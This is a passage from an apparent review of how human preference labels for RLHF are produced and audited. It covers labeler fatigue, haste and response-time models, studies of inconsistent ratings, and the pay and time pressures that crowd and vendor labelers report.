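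The effect of breaks depended on the task. Workers rating the quality of Wikipedia articles completed about five items on average without breaks. The paper's regression implies about three times as many with the game and four and a half times as many with the comic. When workers had to decide whether two database entries described the same thing, the comic nearly tripled the amount of work they completed, and the game had no clear effect. When they made quick judgments about images, the game cut the amount they completed by about half.

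The breaks changed how long people stayed, but changes in speed and accuracy were slight and not statistically significant. A break that keeps tired people working could even increase the share of labels from the end of a long session. In *And Now for Something Completely Different*, Dai, Rzeszotarski and colleagues (2015) continued this work with what they call micro-diversions.

Switching between kinds of work might also cause lapses. Lasecki, Rzeszotarski and colleagues (2015) studied this, along with delays between tasks, in *The Effects of Sequence and Delay on Crowd Work*. In *Chain Reactions*, Cai, Iqbal and Teevan (2016) found that people completed simple writing tasks faster after another task of the same type. Yin, Chen and Sun measured quality in *Task Sequence Design* and found that it was similar whether a task followed an easier or a harder one, although theories of task switching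 predict a difference.

*Break it down* (2015) compared large tasks in arithmetic, sorting and transcription with the same tasks split into small steps. The small steps took longer in total but produced better results, and the researchers suggest that they may also be less affected by interruptions. A developer could similarly ask labelers to check the facts in each answer before choosing an answer, which would help a labeler resume after a phone call.

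### Tiredness and drift

If people grow careless as they work, their labels should get worse later in the job. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports such a decline in a small project. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, labeled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. The researchers measured agreement with a version of kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh. With five possible labels, this means two students agreed on about 94% of tweets at the start and 68% at the end.

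The students also began to give the same label in longer runs. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9, most consistently for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of labeling on autopilot. But the increase is modest, and a careful labeler who saw the final mix of positive, negative and neutral tweets in random order would produce runs of about 1.6 by chance.

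Tracking the students' speed would not have revealed the decline in agreement. The median time per label fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but most of that drop came early, while agreement was still high. Agreement fell most steeply after speed had leveled off. The students also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed on as on tweets they agreed on.

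The best predictor of agreement was how far apart in time the students labeled the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labeled within a minute and 0.65 for tweets where their labels were more than a day apart. The later batches coincided with tests and the end of the semester, and Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that the pressure led students to spread the work over more days. Alternatively, students who labeled the same tweet within a minute may have been sitting together and sometimes discussing it, which would have inflated the early agreement.

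Falling agreement also doesn't show that the answers became more random. Most of the disagreements were about whether a tweet was negative or neutral, which is often unclear in indirect or ironic political comments. Each student may have settled on a different boundary between the two and applied it consistently, in which case the disagreements would reflect stable differences between students rather than a loss of attention.

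Labels can also shift between days without any sign of tiredness. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of rhetorical contrasts in research papers, two people labeled examples in random order and marked some as annoying. One labeler's rate of "annoying" labels stayed flat after the first fifth of the work. The other's rate for recent papers rose from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in the next, but was flat within each batch. Tiredness should build up within a batch, so it is more likely that the labeler's standard changed between batches. The second batch came after an analysis of the first, which could have influenced the labeler.

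The random order limited the damage, because a shift in standards affected every type of example about equally. If a company sends out all its coding prompts in the first week and its medical prompts in the last, any drift in standards looks like a difference between the subjects.

Labels can also depend on the items seen just before. One labeler for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that a text seemed more objective when it followed several highly subjective ones. This is one person's impression, but the paper lists studies that report order effects in other subjective labeling, including 2024 work on hate speech by Beck and others. Such contrasts may do less harm in preference labeling, because a terrible previous pair can make both new answers look good, and the label records only which one is better.

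The order of questions about a single item can also change the labels. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment by Beck and others in which people labeled tweets for hate speech and for offensive language. They marked 46.6% of the tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. Because this shift is consistent, collecting more labels would not remove it. In a preference project, people may likewise make different overall choices if they are first asked about accuracy rather than tone.

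### What haste does to a choice

Many tasks on crowd platforms have tight deadlines. In *Running Out of Time*, Yin, Suri and Gray gave some workers more control over their time within a task, which greatly changed when they worked. This change doesn't show whether their work became more or less accurate.

Psychologists use the drift-diffusion model to connect the time a choice takes with its accuracy. It describes a person's leaning as a quantity that starts at zero and changes over time:

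S(t) = (r(A) − r(B)) × t + W(t)

Here r(A) − r(B) is the reward gap, which pulls the leaning steadily toward the better output, and W(t) is random movement that averages zero. The person chooses A when S reaches an upper limit a, and B when it reaches −a. Someone in a hurry sets the limits closer to zero and so decides on less evidence. The probability of choosing A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−2a(r(A) − r(B)))

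At a = 1/2 this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Smaller limits give the temperature formula with θ = 2a, so this kind of haste shrinks every reward gap by the same factor. The table compares an unhurried labeler with one who halves the limits. The times are averages, scaled so that the unhurried labeler takes 60 seconds to choose between equally good outputs.

| True reward gap | Unhurried: picks the better output | Time | Hurried: picks the better output | Time |
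|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 55 s | 62% | 15 s |
| 3 | 95% | 36 s | 82% | 13 s |
| 5 | 99% | 24 s | 92% | 10 s |

A 2010 experiment by Milosavljevic and others, cited in *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), found that the drift diffusion model can account for the accuracy and speed of people's choices under high and low time pressure. But in that model, a hurried person still weighs the same qualities, only for less time. A labeler who responds to a deadline by looking only at length would be drawn to the longer answer and could prefer it even when it is clearly worse.

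### Fast answers and slow answers

A fast answer may mean that the choice was easy, that the labeler was in a hurry, or that the labeler didn't read. It may also come from practice. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) reports that labeling times drop over roughly the first 25 tweets of a session. A slow answer may come from a hard choice, a phone call or a search for facts. Clifford and Jerit chose not to time their knowledge questions because a long delay could have meant distraction as easily as looking up the answer.

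How a labeler's times vary across many items is more informative than any single time. In the table, the unhurried labeler takes more than twice as long on pairs with a gap of 1 as on pairs with a gap of 5, while the hurried labeler's times hardly differ. Someone who clicks at random should be equally fast on easy and hard pairs. To use this pattern, a developer needs a separate measure of each pair's difficulty, such as how often other labelers disagree about it.

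Recent work on preference learning instead uses response times to estimate how strong a preference is. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out that the times take almost no effort to collect. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model given only examples of a person's choices cannot always adapt to new rewards, and that adding response times removes this obstacle. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) applies the idea to people whose preferences differ.

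The advantage follows from the drift-diffusion model. A choice of A counts as +1/2 and a choice of B as −1/2, the two limits for an unhurried labeler. The random movement averages zero, so the average choice equals the reward gap multiplied by the average time. Dividing the average choice by the average time therefore gives the gap.

Quick coin flips distort this estimate very little. Suppose careful answers take 60 seconds on average, and 30% of the labels are coin flips that take 3 seconds each. The coin flips add nothing to the average choice and very little to the average time, so the estimate is 98% of the true gap. An estimate based on the choices alone would put a true gap of 1 at 0.67.

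Interruptions do much more harm. If a labeler who averages a minute per item takes a ten-minute phone call during one item in ten, the average recorded time doubles and the estimated gap halves, even if every label is as careful as before. Haste has the opposite effect. If a hurried labeler halves the limits without the developer knowing, the estimate is twice the true gap. *Preference Learning with Response Time* proposes a training method that keeps small errors in the model of response times from biasing the reward, but frequent phone calls would cause larger errors.

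Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues propose ResponseRank, a method that relies on weaker assumptions. It ranks comparisons by response time, normally within one labeler's work to allow for differences in speed between labelers, and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger reward gaps. But a random choice made in 3 seconds would rank as one of the labeler's strongest preferences, so the method could give careless choices the most influence.

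In simulations, ResponseRank matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61% to 83% as much data, though the simulated response times came from models in which stronger preferences produce faster choices. Kaufmann and colleagues also tried the method on MultiPref, a dataset of real comparisons of language model outputs by 227 crowd workers, but the version that used response times performed poorly. They suggest that other tasks obscured the link between response time and preference strength, because the recorded time also included rating the strength of each preference and writing a justification.

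The same method worked better when it ranked comparisons by how much labelers agreed. This raised the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a separate test, by 3 percentage points over ordinary training. Recording response times requires no extra labels, but measuring agreement this way took four labels for every pair.

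## Consistency audits of preference datasets

Audits of finished datasets measure how often the labels conflict, but they rarely show why. Experiments on pay, fatigue and haste suggest what could make labels unreliable.

### Agreement between labelers

The early RLHF papers reported how often two people chose the same output. In *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues found that researchers comparing summaries agreed about 73% of the time, and that hired labelers agreed with researchers about 77% of the time. In 2022, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues reported about 73% agreement among the labelers who produced the training data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and about 77% among a separate group whose labels they did not use for training. Bai, Jones and colleagues, who trained an early Anthropic assistant the same year, found only about 63% agreement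 between the company's researchers and its labelers.

The researchers in the summary project had good reason to read closely, yet they agreed with each other no more often than they agreed with the labelers, so most of the disagreement in that project probably came from close or difficult pairs. The agreement rate alone could not have shown this. In the mixture model, two labelers agree with probability 1/2 + 2η²(p − 1/2)². A rate of 73% could come from fully careful labelers (η = 1) drawn from a population that splits 84 to 16 on every pair (p = 0.84), or from labelers who would be unanimous if they read everything (p = 1) but who read only 68% of the items (η = 0.68).

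Agreement looks much higher in recent open datasets. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes 40,476 comparisons collected for Nvidia, reports a weighted kappa of 0.890. More than half of the comparisons come from specialists in science, programming or languages other than English. But this figure is not comparable with a simple percentage, because weighted kappa counts each disagreement by the square of its size. A two-point difference between labelers counts four times as much as a one-point difference. Given the spread of scores in the dataset, 0.890 corresponds to a typical difference of a little under one point on a scale from −3 to 3, and two labelers that close can still disagree about which of two similar answers is better.

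Published agreement also depends on how the labels are checked before publication. For the earlier dataset in *HelpSteer2* (2024), about 1,000 labelers scored single answers from 0 to 4 on several qualities. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by kappa, was initially 0.465. It was 0.706 after the labeling vendor had at least two people review every label and ran automated checks.

This rise allows a rough estimate of how many scores were random. Two scores are related only if both labelers were paying attention, so kappa is proportional to η². If the review replaced every random score with a careful one and changed nothing else, the rise from 0.465 to 0.706 implies a starting η of 0.81, meaning that about a fifth of the original scores were random. But reviewers presumably also corrected honest misreadings of the guidelines and pulled unusual opinions toward a common standard, and they may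 have missed some random scores.

### When the question changes form

Researchers can find out whether disagreement comes from the items, the labelers or the task by giving the same people the same items in two forms. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) did this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, with 33 graduate students and 720 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset. In one task, the students scored each answer separately from 1 to 5. In the other, done at a different time and in a different order, they saw both answers and chose the better one or neither. Two students labeled each pair. The table converts the separate scores into choices, so a student who gave answer A a 4 and answer B a 2 counts as choosing A. In the remaining cases, only one of the two labels showed a preference.

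| Labels compared | Same result | Opposite choices |
|---|---|---|
| Two students, both choosing between answers | 59% | 19% |
| Two students, both scoring answers separately | 54% | 14% |
| One student, choosing and scoring | 60% | 12% |

Students' scores matched their own earlier choices, or the reverse, about as often as two students' judgments matched on the same task. Students reversed themselves 12% of the time, which is less often than they contradicted each other but still high for one person judging the same two answers. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that scoring answers and choosing between them may measure related but different things. They also found no evidence that choosing is more reliable than scoring, although its supposed reliability is a common reason for collecting comparisons.

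However, they did not ask anyone the same question twice in the same form, so nobody can tell how much of the 12% comes from the change of form and how much would have appeared anyway, through lapses of attention or weak opinions. The students had little outside incentive to be careful, since they had volunteered as part of a course and their agreement with each other did not affect their grades. "Quality" was also deliberately left undefined in the instructions, so a student who took it to mean accuracy could disagree with one who took it to mean politeness without either being careless.

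Dsouza and Kovatchev also argue that few items are ambiguous in themselves. They call an item ambiguous if two students' labels differed by at least three points, which happened for about 10% of the separate scores and 13% of the comparisons. The ambiguous items in the two tasks overlapped by only 25%, compared with the little over 10% expected if the two sets were unrelated.

But two labelers per item are too few to identify which items are ambiguous. Suppose half of the items are hard, and each hard item has a one-in-four chance of producing a large conflict in either task. About 13% of the items would then look ambiguous in each task, and only 25% of those would also look ambiguous in the other, even though the same items were hard both times. Random clicks would also produce low overlap, because a student's attention would lapse on different items each time. The low overlap is therefore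 evidence against a small set of items that always divide people, but it does not show that the form of the question matters more than the items.

The same data show how easily filtering can make a dataset look reliable. When Dsouza and Kovatchev dropped the ambiguous comparisons, weighted kappa rose from 0.43 to 0.72, as it was bound to do once the largest disagreements were gone. The remaining labels were only slightly more stable, with the rate at which students matched their own labels across the two tasks rising from 60% to 62%.

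For *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected scores from 1 to 7 for individual answers, and separately asked people which answer in each pair was better or whether the two were equal. The scores and the direct comparisons gave different results for 59% of 500 pairs. In most of these cases, one method gave a tie and the other a winner. The two methods gave opposite winners for 14% of all pairs, close to the 12% in the student experiment.

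Even the milder figure is bad, because the labels matched only 41% of the time, and unrelated labels would have matched 33% of the time given how often people chose each option. When both labels indicated a winner, it was the same one in 66% of cases. Some of this is ordinary disagreement between people, since those who compared a pair had not necessarily scored it. Even when four people did the same comparison task, the fourth matched the majority of the other three only 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when just one side called a tie. Random answers in the same proportions would have scored about 55%.

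Such mismatches can occur without carelessness. When Bansal and colleagues gave both tasks to GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI language model that does not get bored or distracted, its scores and comparisons gave different results for 58% of about 42,000 pairs. Its outright reversals were rarer, at 9%, partly because it called more ties. Among people, mismatches were most common where the two answers seemed close in quality, which is also where honest judgment is least stable.

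Bansal and colleagues suggest that people attend to different qualities when they score one answer than when they compare two, and they asked some labelers to explain their choices. In one example, people comparing two answers preferred the denser one, while people scoring that answer alone marked it down for its density. The paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, with people scoring dense answers higher but preferring accurate ones in comparisons. A few explanations after the fact are therefore weak evidence about which qualities each task favors.

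Which reward model looked better also depended on whether people compared answers or scored them. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, using GPT-3.5-Turbo's labels for both. For each of 553 prompts, they generated 64 answers with a small language model and kept the answer that each reward model ranked highest. When people compared answers, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate against a reference model by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people scored answers, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5.0 for the one trained on scores.

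### The same person and the same item

A more direct test of a labeler's reliability is to check cases where they rated the same thing twice. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) searched two datasets for such cases to find out whether labels reflect preferences at all. Survey researchers have studied this question since the 1960s. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same policy question months apart were almost uncorrelated. He called these answers non-attitudes, given by people who had no opinion but wanted to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant.

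Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish between non-attitudes, constructed preferences and measurement artifacts. People form constructed preferences on the spot from whatever the wording or the moment brings to mind. Measurement artifacts come from failures of the rating process, such as misunderstanding the scale or not reading the answer. A developer should discard non-attitudes, elicit constructed preferences more carefully, and address measurement artifacts by repairing the task or screening labelers.

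The first dataset, PRISM (Kirk et al., 2024), contains people's scores, on a 100-point scale, for chatbot answers in conversations they had themselves. In the second, PluriHarms (2026), people in the United States rated how harmful English prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues used a program to find pairs of similar prompts with ratings from the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings were at least 15 points apart. This was true of 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

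Both percentages include differences that a careful person might have intended. Nearly all of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In the other 71, the person may have liked one answer better. A robustness check in the same paper, with the same similarity threshold, gives an inconsistency rate of 54.9% among 43,933 pairs. PRISM shows people several answers to an opening message, so many of these pairs may be different answers to the same message, which the scores are meant to distinguish.

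The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from 100 people and just seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged that four of the seven pairs differed in a way that should affect the ratings. For example, one prompt asked how a school records grades, while its partner asked what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. The breakdown in their appendix implies that in about 106 of the 240 cases counted as inconsistent, the person rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected. Under a stricter definition, which counts only large differences between equivalent prompts and cases where someone rated the less harmful prompt clearly higher, 11.6% of the observations were inconsistent.

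Ratings of the other three pairs, which differ only in wording, are more informative.

| Subject of both prompts | Average harm ratings | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app for security research | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding the safety systems of a nuclear reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

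One person rated the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute such differences to wording. The averages for the reactor pair support this explanation, because random errors would not produce a 15-point difference in the group's average harm ratings. But the two versions may not be equivalent. The first is an instruction to ignore alarms while rapidly raising the reactor's activity, and the second is a request for more power output, so some people may have seen a real difference. In the security pair, the errors went in both directions and nearly canceled out, as they would if people were inattentive or undecided.

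### Forty-four conflicting ratings

To rule out differences between items, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the PRISM cases to those in which one person had twice rated the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. This left 44 pairs of ratings, and the two ratings in a pair differed by 35 points on average. They classed 25 of the pairs (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, 4 (9%) as measurement artifacts and 1 as a real but unsettled opinion.

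In the clearest example of a non-attitude, a person wrote "Hello", the model offered to help, and the person scored this reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. As an example of a constructed preference, the researchers cite a person who gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same noncommittal answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the person had in mind. In an example of a measurement artifact, an answer merely repeated the user's message, and someone scored it 1 on one occasion and 47 on another, which suggests that they had not read it the second time.

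The researchers could not observe what anyone was thinking, so they inferred the cause of each conflict from the content. They considered the type of message, whether the answer was clearly good or bad, how extreme the scores were, whether different standards could conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference. If they could think of no reason to prefer one score to another, they usually classed the conflict as a non-attitude. They put all 18 conflicts over greetings, thanks and similar exchanges in this category. That pattern follows largely from how Ghafouri and colleagues assigned their categories, although they treat it as support for those categories.

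The procedure can detect carelessness only when an answer is so bad that a high score shows the labeler wasn't paying attention. Someone who dragged the slider to 10 without reading a good greeting would be classified as having no opinion. One labeler scored an accurate explanation of geocaching, a treasure-hunting game, at 89 and then at 15. The researchers saw no flaw that could explain the low score and inferred a non-attitude, but a lapse of attention explains it at least as well. Up to 29 of the 44 conflicts, or 66%, could therefore be careless, and the 9% is closer to a minimum than to an estimate.

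Raters may also have had good reasons for scoring inconsistently. The same reply can deserve different scores in different conversations, and a greeting may have looked better or worse beside the other models' greetings. The three scores for "Hello" also form three conflicting pairs, so one person may account for three of the 25 non-attitudes. Even if all 44 cases were independent and correctly classed, the 57% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

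More seriously, Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases because the scores conflicted, and they acknowledge that this prevents them from estimating how common non-attitudes are in general. The 25 would be alarming if people had rated only a hundred answers twice, but much less so if they had given stable scores to thousands of other repeated answers.

### A lean toward permissive judgments

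Ghafouri and colleagues also claim that the less consistent labelers in PluriHarms tend to give lower harm ratings. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how widely each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings, so a ratio near 1 means that the ratings within a theme were about as scattered as a random selection. They split the labelers at the median ratio, and the half with the lower ratios, which they call more consistent, gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Across all labelers, the correlation between the ratio and the average rating was −0.65.

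Unlike symmetric noise, a lean of this kind does not average out. Suppose the more consistent half of raters give a prompt an average rating of 56 and the less consistent half give it 43. The overall average is 49.5, so a developer who treats anything above 50 as harmful would accept the prompt. If the less consistent half had instead scattered their ratings more widely around 56, the overall average would be about 56 and the prompt would count as harmful.

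In a simulation, Ghafouri and colleagues drew panels of five labelers and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful. They report that removing the less consistent labelers changed the verdict for 18.6% of prompts. According to the appendix, 17 prompts changed when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. Together, these counts would make up 18.6% if there were about 150 prompts, in which case removing the less consistent half changed about 11% of the verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

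It is also unclear whether the people they would remove are unreliable. The ratio compares a person's ratings of different prompts, not repeated ratings of one prompt, so someone who draws sharp distinctions within a theme can look inconsistent. For example, given four prompts about violence and four harmless ones about privacy, one labeler might rate all the violent prompts 100 and the rest 0, while another rates only the two worst violent prompts 100 and the rest 0. Even if both would repeat every rating exactly, the ratio counts only the first as perfectly consistent. The second is also more permissive, so some of the correlation between inconsistency and permissiveness may come from the measure itself.

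Random clicking is a less likely explanation for the 13-point gap. Random positions on a 100-point slider average 50, and the average rating for the fourteen prompts in the seven pairs above is 55. If that is typical of the dataset, and the two halves are equally far above and below it, the stricter half average about 62 and the permissive half about 48. Random clicks would have to make up practically all of the permissive half's ratings to bring their average down that far. A careless labeler who leaves the slider near zero would lower the average much faster, so this shortcut could explain the gap.

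### Inattention or missing opinions

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the view that most of the inconsistency they found is simple inattention. They say it persists among people who pass attention checks and answer unambiguous items consistently, and that it varies with wording and content. If inattention were the main cause, clearer tasks and better screening would remove the inconsistency, and developers would not need a theory of non-attitudes.

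The first reply is not backed by figures, and attention checks are too crude to be strong evidence. In the mixture model, a labeler who judges only 80% of items with care still passes three golden questions in a row 73% of the time, and more often if the checks are recognizable. Passing therefore rules out a labeler who reads nothing, but not one whose attention comes and goes.

The variation in conflict rates between prompt pairs is better evidence. Almost everyone considers both Goldman Sachs prompts harmless, so that pair works much like a golden question. If large conflicts came only from people moving the slider at random on a fixed share of items, regardless of subject, they would be about as common on this pair as on the other two. But 5% of people gave sharply different ratings to the Goldman Sachs prompts, compared with 22% and 24% for the security and reactor prompts. This suggests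 that random lapses explain roughly 5 percentage points of the conflict on the harder pairs, or less than a quarter of it.

This estimate comes from one pair and 100 people, so the true rate could be from about 2% to 11%. It also misses people who leave the slider near zero, because that is the expected answer to a harmless question. People may also read technical prompts less closely, so inattention could vary with content. The comparison still makes it more likely that weak or wording-dependent opinions are the main cause of conflict on difficult prompts.

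The inconsistency also doesn't seem to come from a few bad labelers. The ratios form a continuous range, with no separate cluster of unreliable people. In a statistical model of the ratios, differences between people account for about a tenth of the unexplained variation and differences between themes for about half. Age, education, politics and other recorded traits barely predict the ratios. These results make it hard to blame a careless minority, and even harder to screen one out in advance, but they don't rule out occasional lapses by everybody.

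As the formula for repeated items showed, careless clicks and missing opinions can look exactly alike in the data. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a richer noise model could account for both, but argue that it would hide the difference between labels with no information about values and labels that are informative only under a particular wording. This difference matters most when the developer decides what to change. Better pay or a quieter room might get a labeler to read the second answer, but neither would give that person an opinion about which of two greetings is friendlier, so it makes more sense to stop asking that question.

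Developers could design a dataset to separate the two causes. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each labeler's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. Twenty repeats, like twenty golden questions, are too few to judge an individual, but pooling them over a hundred labelers would estimate the overall consistency rate to within about two percentage points.

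If some of the repeats were golden questions, the developer could also estimate how much of the inconsistency came from lapses. Suppose labelers repeated their answers on 90% of the golden questions and 80% of the ordinary pairs. If a labeler who skips an item skips it both times, the 90% figure implies a commitment level of 0.8. Lapses would then account for half of the changed answers on ordinary pairs. The other half would come from labelers who read both responses but could not settle on a preference.

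## Reports from labeling work as it is done

Auditors of a finished dataset usually have to guess how the labelers worked, because AI companies rarely publish pay rates, deadlines or rules for removing workers. Outsiders learn about these conditions mainly from labeling companies, unions, journalists, lawyers and workers. Most of these sources have a reason to make the work look better or worse than it is, and few studied a representative sample. Their accounts can still show whether the incentives in the models and experiments exist in the industry.

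### Who hires the labelers

AI companies buy much of their preference data from vendors. Lambert describes a typical contract, worth about $500,000, in which the two sides agree on detailed instructions and the vendor delivers labels in weekly batches for six weeks. The buyer expects to throw out more of the early batches because of quality problems, and hopes the model will visibly improve by the fourth or fifth week. Lambert adds that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action.

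Vendors often hire workers through other companies. Google uses GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, which had about 1,400 people rating and correcting the output of Google's AI products in May 2025, according to *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025). Pay started at $16 an hour, or $20 for people with advanced degrees. Workers hired through staffing agencies earned about two-thirds as much as their coworkers. GlobalLogic declined to comment, and Google said that Hitachi, as the employer, was responsible for working conditions. Google also said that it audits suppliers against a code of conduct, according to *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025).

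Moral hazard therefore arises at two levels, because the AI company can't see how closely a labeler reads or how thoroughly the vendor checks the work. A vendor that competes on speed also pushes its labelers to work quickly.

Two 2025 surveys of people who do this work in the United States give very different impressions of them. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 people at 28 vendors and interviewed 15 of them (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025). The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, and 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (Oxford Economics, 2025) surveyed 914 people on Outlier, a labeling platform owned by the vendor Scale AI. Of these, 84% had at least a bachelor's degree, 94% named income as a reason for doing the work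 and 91% named flexibility.

Scale AI commissioned the second survey, as The National's *An Oxford Economics report says that AI data annotators are a 'key enabler of AI growth'* (2025) reports. The union organizes the kind of workers it surveyed and found its respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to answer. Its respondents also included content moderators and writers, but some did work very close to preference labeling. One man, for example, compares the results of two versions of Google's search algorithm side by side.

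In both surveys, many people did labeling alongside other commitments. Oxford Economics found that 94% of its respondents had other professional or academic activities, and 55% of the union's respondents had at least one other job. Many labelers may therefore be tired when they start, or work with a child in the room, as one mother in the union's survey does. Neither survey measured whether this affected the labels.

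### What each way of paying rewards

Mercor, a vendor that recruits specialists for AI companies, describes the side effects of different pay rules in its customer guide, *Incentive Structures*.

| Pay rule | What the labeler has a reason to do | Remedy and its drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum per task | Hurry, skim the instructions and pick the easiest tasks | Adjust pay for quality, which leads to disputes about scores |
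| Hourly pay | Take longer than necessary | Monitor how long each labeler takes, and limit the paid time per task |
| Hourly pay with a time limit per task | Avoid complex tasks that would run over | None given |
| Hourly pay plus a bonus per task | Rush | Add a quality requirement |

Mercor recommends hourly pay, at least at the start of a project, in a guide that contains no data. Its fee is a fixed percentage of what labelers earn, so it has a financial interest in longer hours and higher rates. Its criticism of payment per task is consistent with the piece-rate calculation above, in which guessing saved time without reducing pay. But an hourly wage removes only the reason to hurry. A labeler who daydreams for ten minutes and then guesses earns as much as one who reads for ten minutes, and time-tracking software can't easily distinguish the two.

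Many hourly jobs also have time limits. Of the people in the union's survey, 69% had to meet "average estimated times" for their tasks, and more than half of those said the times were often too short to do the task accurately. A man who rates content for Google through the vendor Telus said he has five minutes to check a YouTube video for rule violations, even if it lasts three hours. If he takes ten minutes, he is paid for five. At $14 an hour, the wage two other Telus workers reported, taking ten minutes would cut his hourly earnings to $7. Past the limit, an hourly wage works like a piece rate, because workers aren't paid for the extra time.

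A former Outlier worker described projects with a harsher limit, where a task expired after an hour and paid nothing if it was unfinished. Near the deadline, a labeler who stops to look up one more fact risks losing the whole hour's pay, and can avoid that by guessing. This gives labelers the strongest reason to guess on the items that take them longest, which are often the hard ones.

Workers in better-paid jobs also face this pressure. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert, identified as Victoria, whom a talent broker hired for a project at a leading AI lab. Soon after she began, the client sharply cut the time for each task, and workers were no longer paid for tasks that ran over. The number of people on the project also tripled, so they had to compete for tasks.

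More than 60% of the union's respondents said they had skipped tasks or passed them on because they had too little time, and 33% said they did so frequently every week. Skipping avoids a hasty label, but it changes who labels which tasks. A long pair of answers may go from one person to the next until it reaches someone willing to click without reading. Carelessness would then be most common on long answers. In the earlier example with three outputs, this pattern was enough to reverse a ranking even though the careless clicks were random.

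Given the laboratory evidence on time pressure, time limits probably cause some loss of accuracy. A vendor could measure the loss by giving two groups the same items, one with a five-minute limit and the other with a ten-minute limit, but none of these accounts includes such a comparison.

Sometimes the instructions call for a quick judgment. When Google was training Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, it told labelers to grade some answers from their current knowledge or a quick web search, according to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*. The guidelines said labelers did not need to do "a rigorous fact check", and one training example concerned the dosage of a blood pressure drug. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that in late 2024 Google also changed its policy for labelers who lacked the expertise to judge an answer. It had encouraged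 them to pass the answer on, but now encouraged them to rate the parts they understood.

A labeler who follows such rules is doing the job as instructed. In Liu and colleagues' model, even a company that could observe effort would not pay for full attention, and Google may have decided that more checking was not worth the cost. But the resulting errors are unlikely to be random, because labelers with the same instructions who can't verify a dosage all have to judge the answer by how confident or complete it sounds.

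### Unpaid time, quality scores and suspension

Employers affect the quality of labels before paid work begins. In the union's survey, 26% of respondents and 56% of independent contractors received no pay for training. Over half (53%) received no pay for taking qualification tests. Workers who aren't paid to learn the rules have a reason to skim them and get to the paid work. Saving money this way may leave the AI company with less accurate labels, since workers in the wheelchair-access experiment gained far more accuracy from detailed rules than from a bonus.

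Unpaid waiting gives workers a strong reason to accept any task that appears, even if it concerns a subject they know nothing about. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for such time. Someone who works the median 29 hours at $15 and waits another eight hours unpaid earns an average of $11.76 an hour. In the same survey, 46% said that at least several times a week they received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Unpaid time is common outside the United States too. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study in which platform workers in poorer countries averaged 22.7 hours a week, of which 7.8 were unpaid.

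Vendors try to counter carelessness with quality scores. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas who rates AI responses told the union that the company expected 97% accuracy. That target is reasonable for questions of fact but not for close comparisons. If "accuracy" means agreement with a reviewer, two careful people with ordinary differences of opinion would reach 97% only on pairs where about 98% of people prefer the same response. On closer pairs, a labeler who has to score 97% does better by predicting the reviewer's choice than by reporting their own opinion, and the labels then overstate how much people agree.

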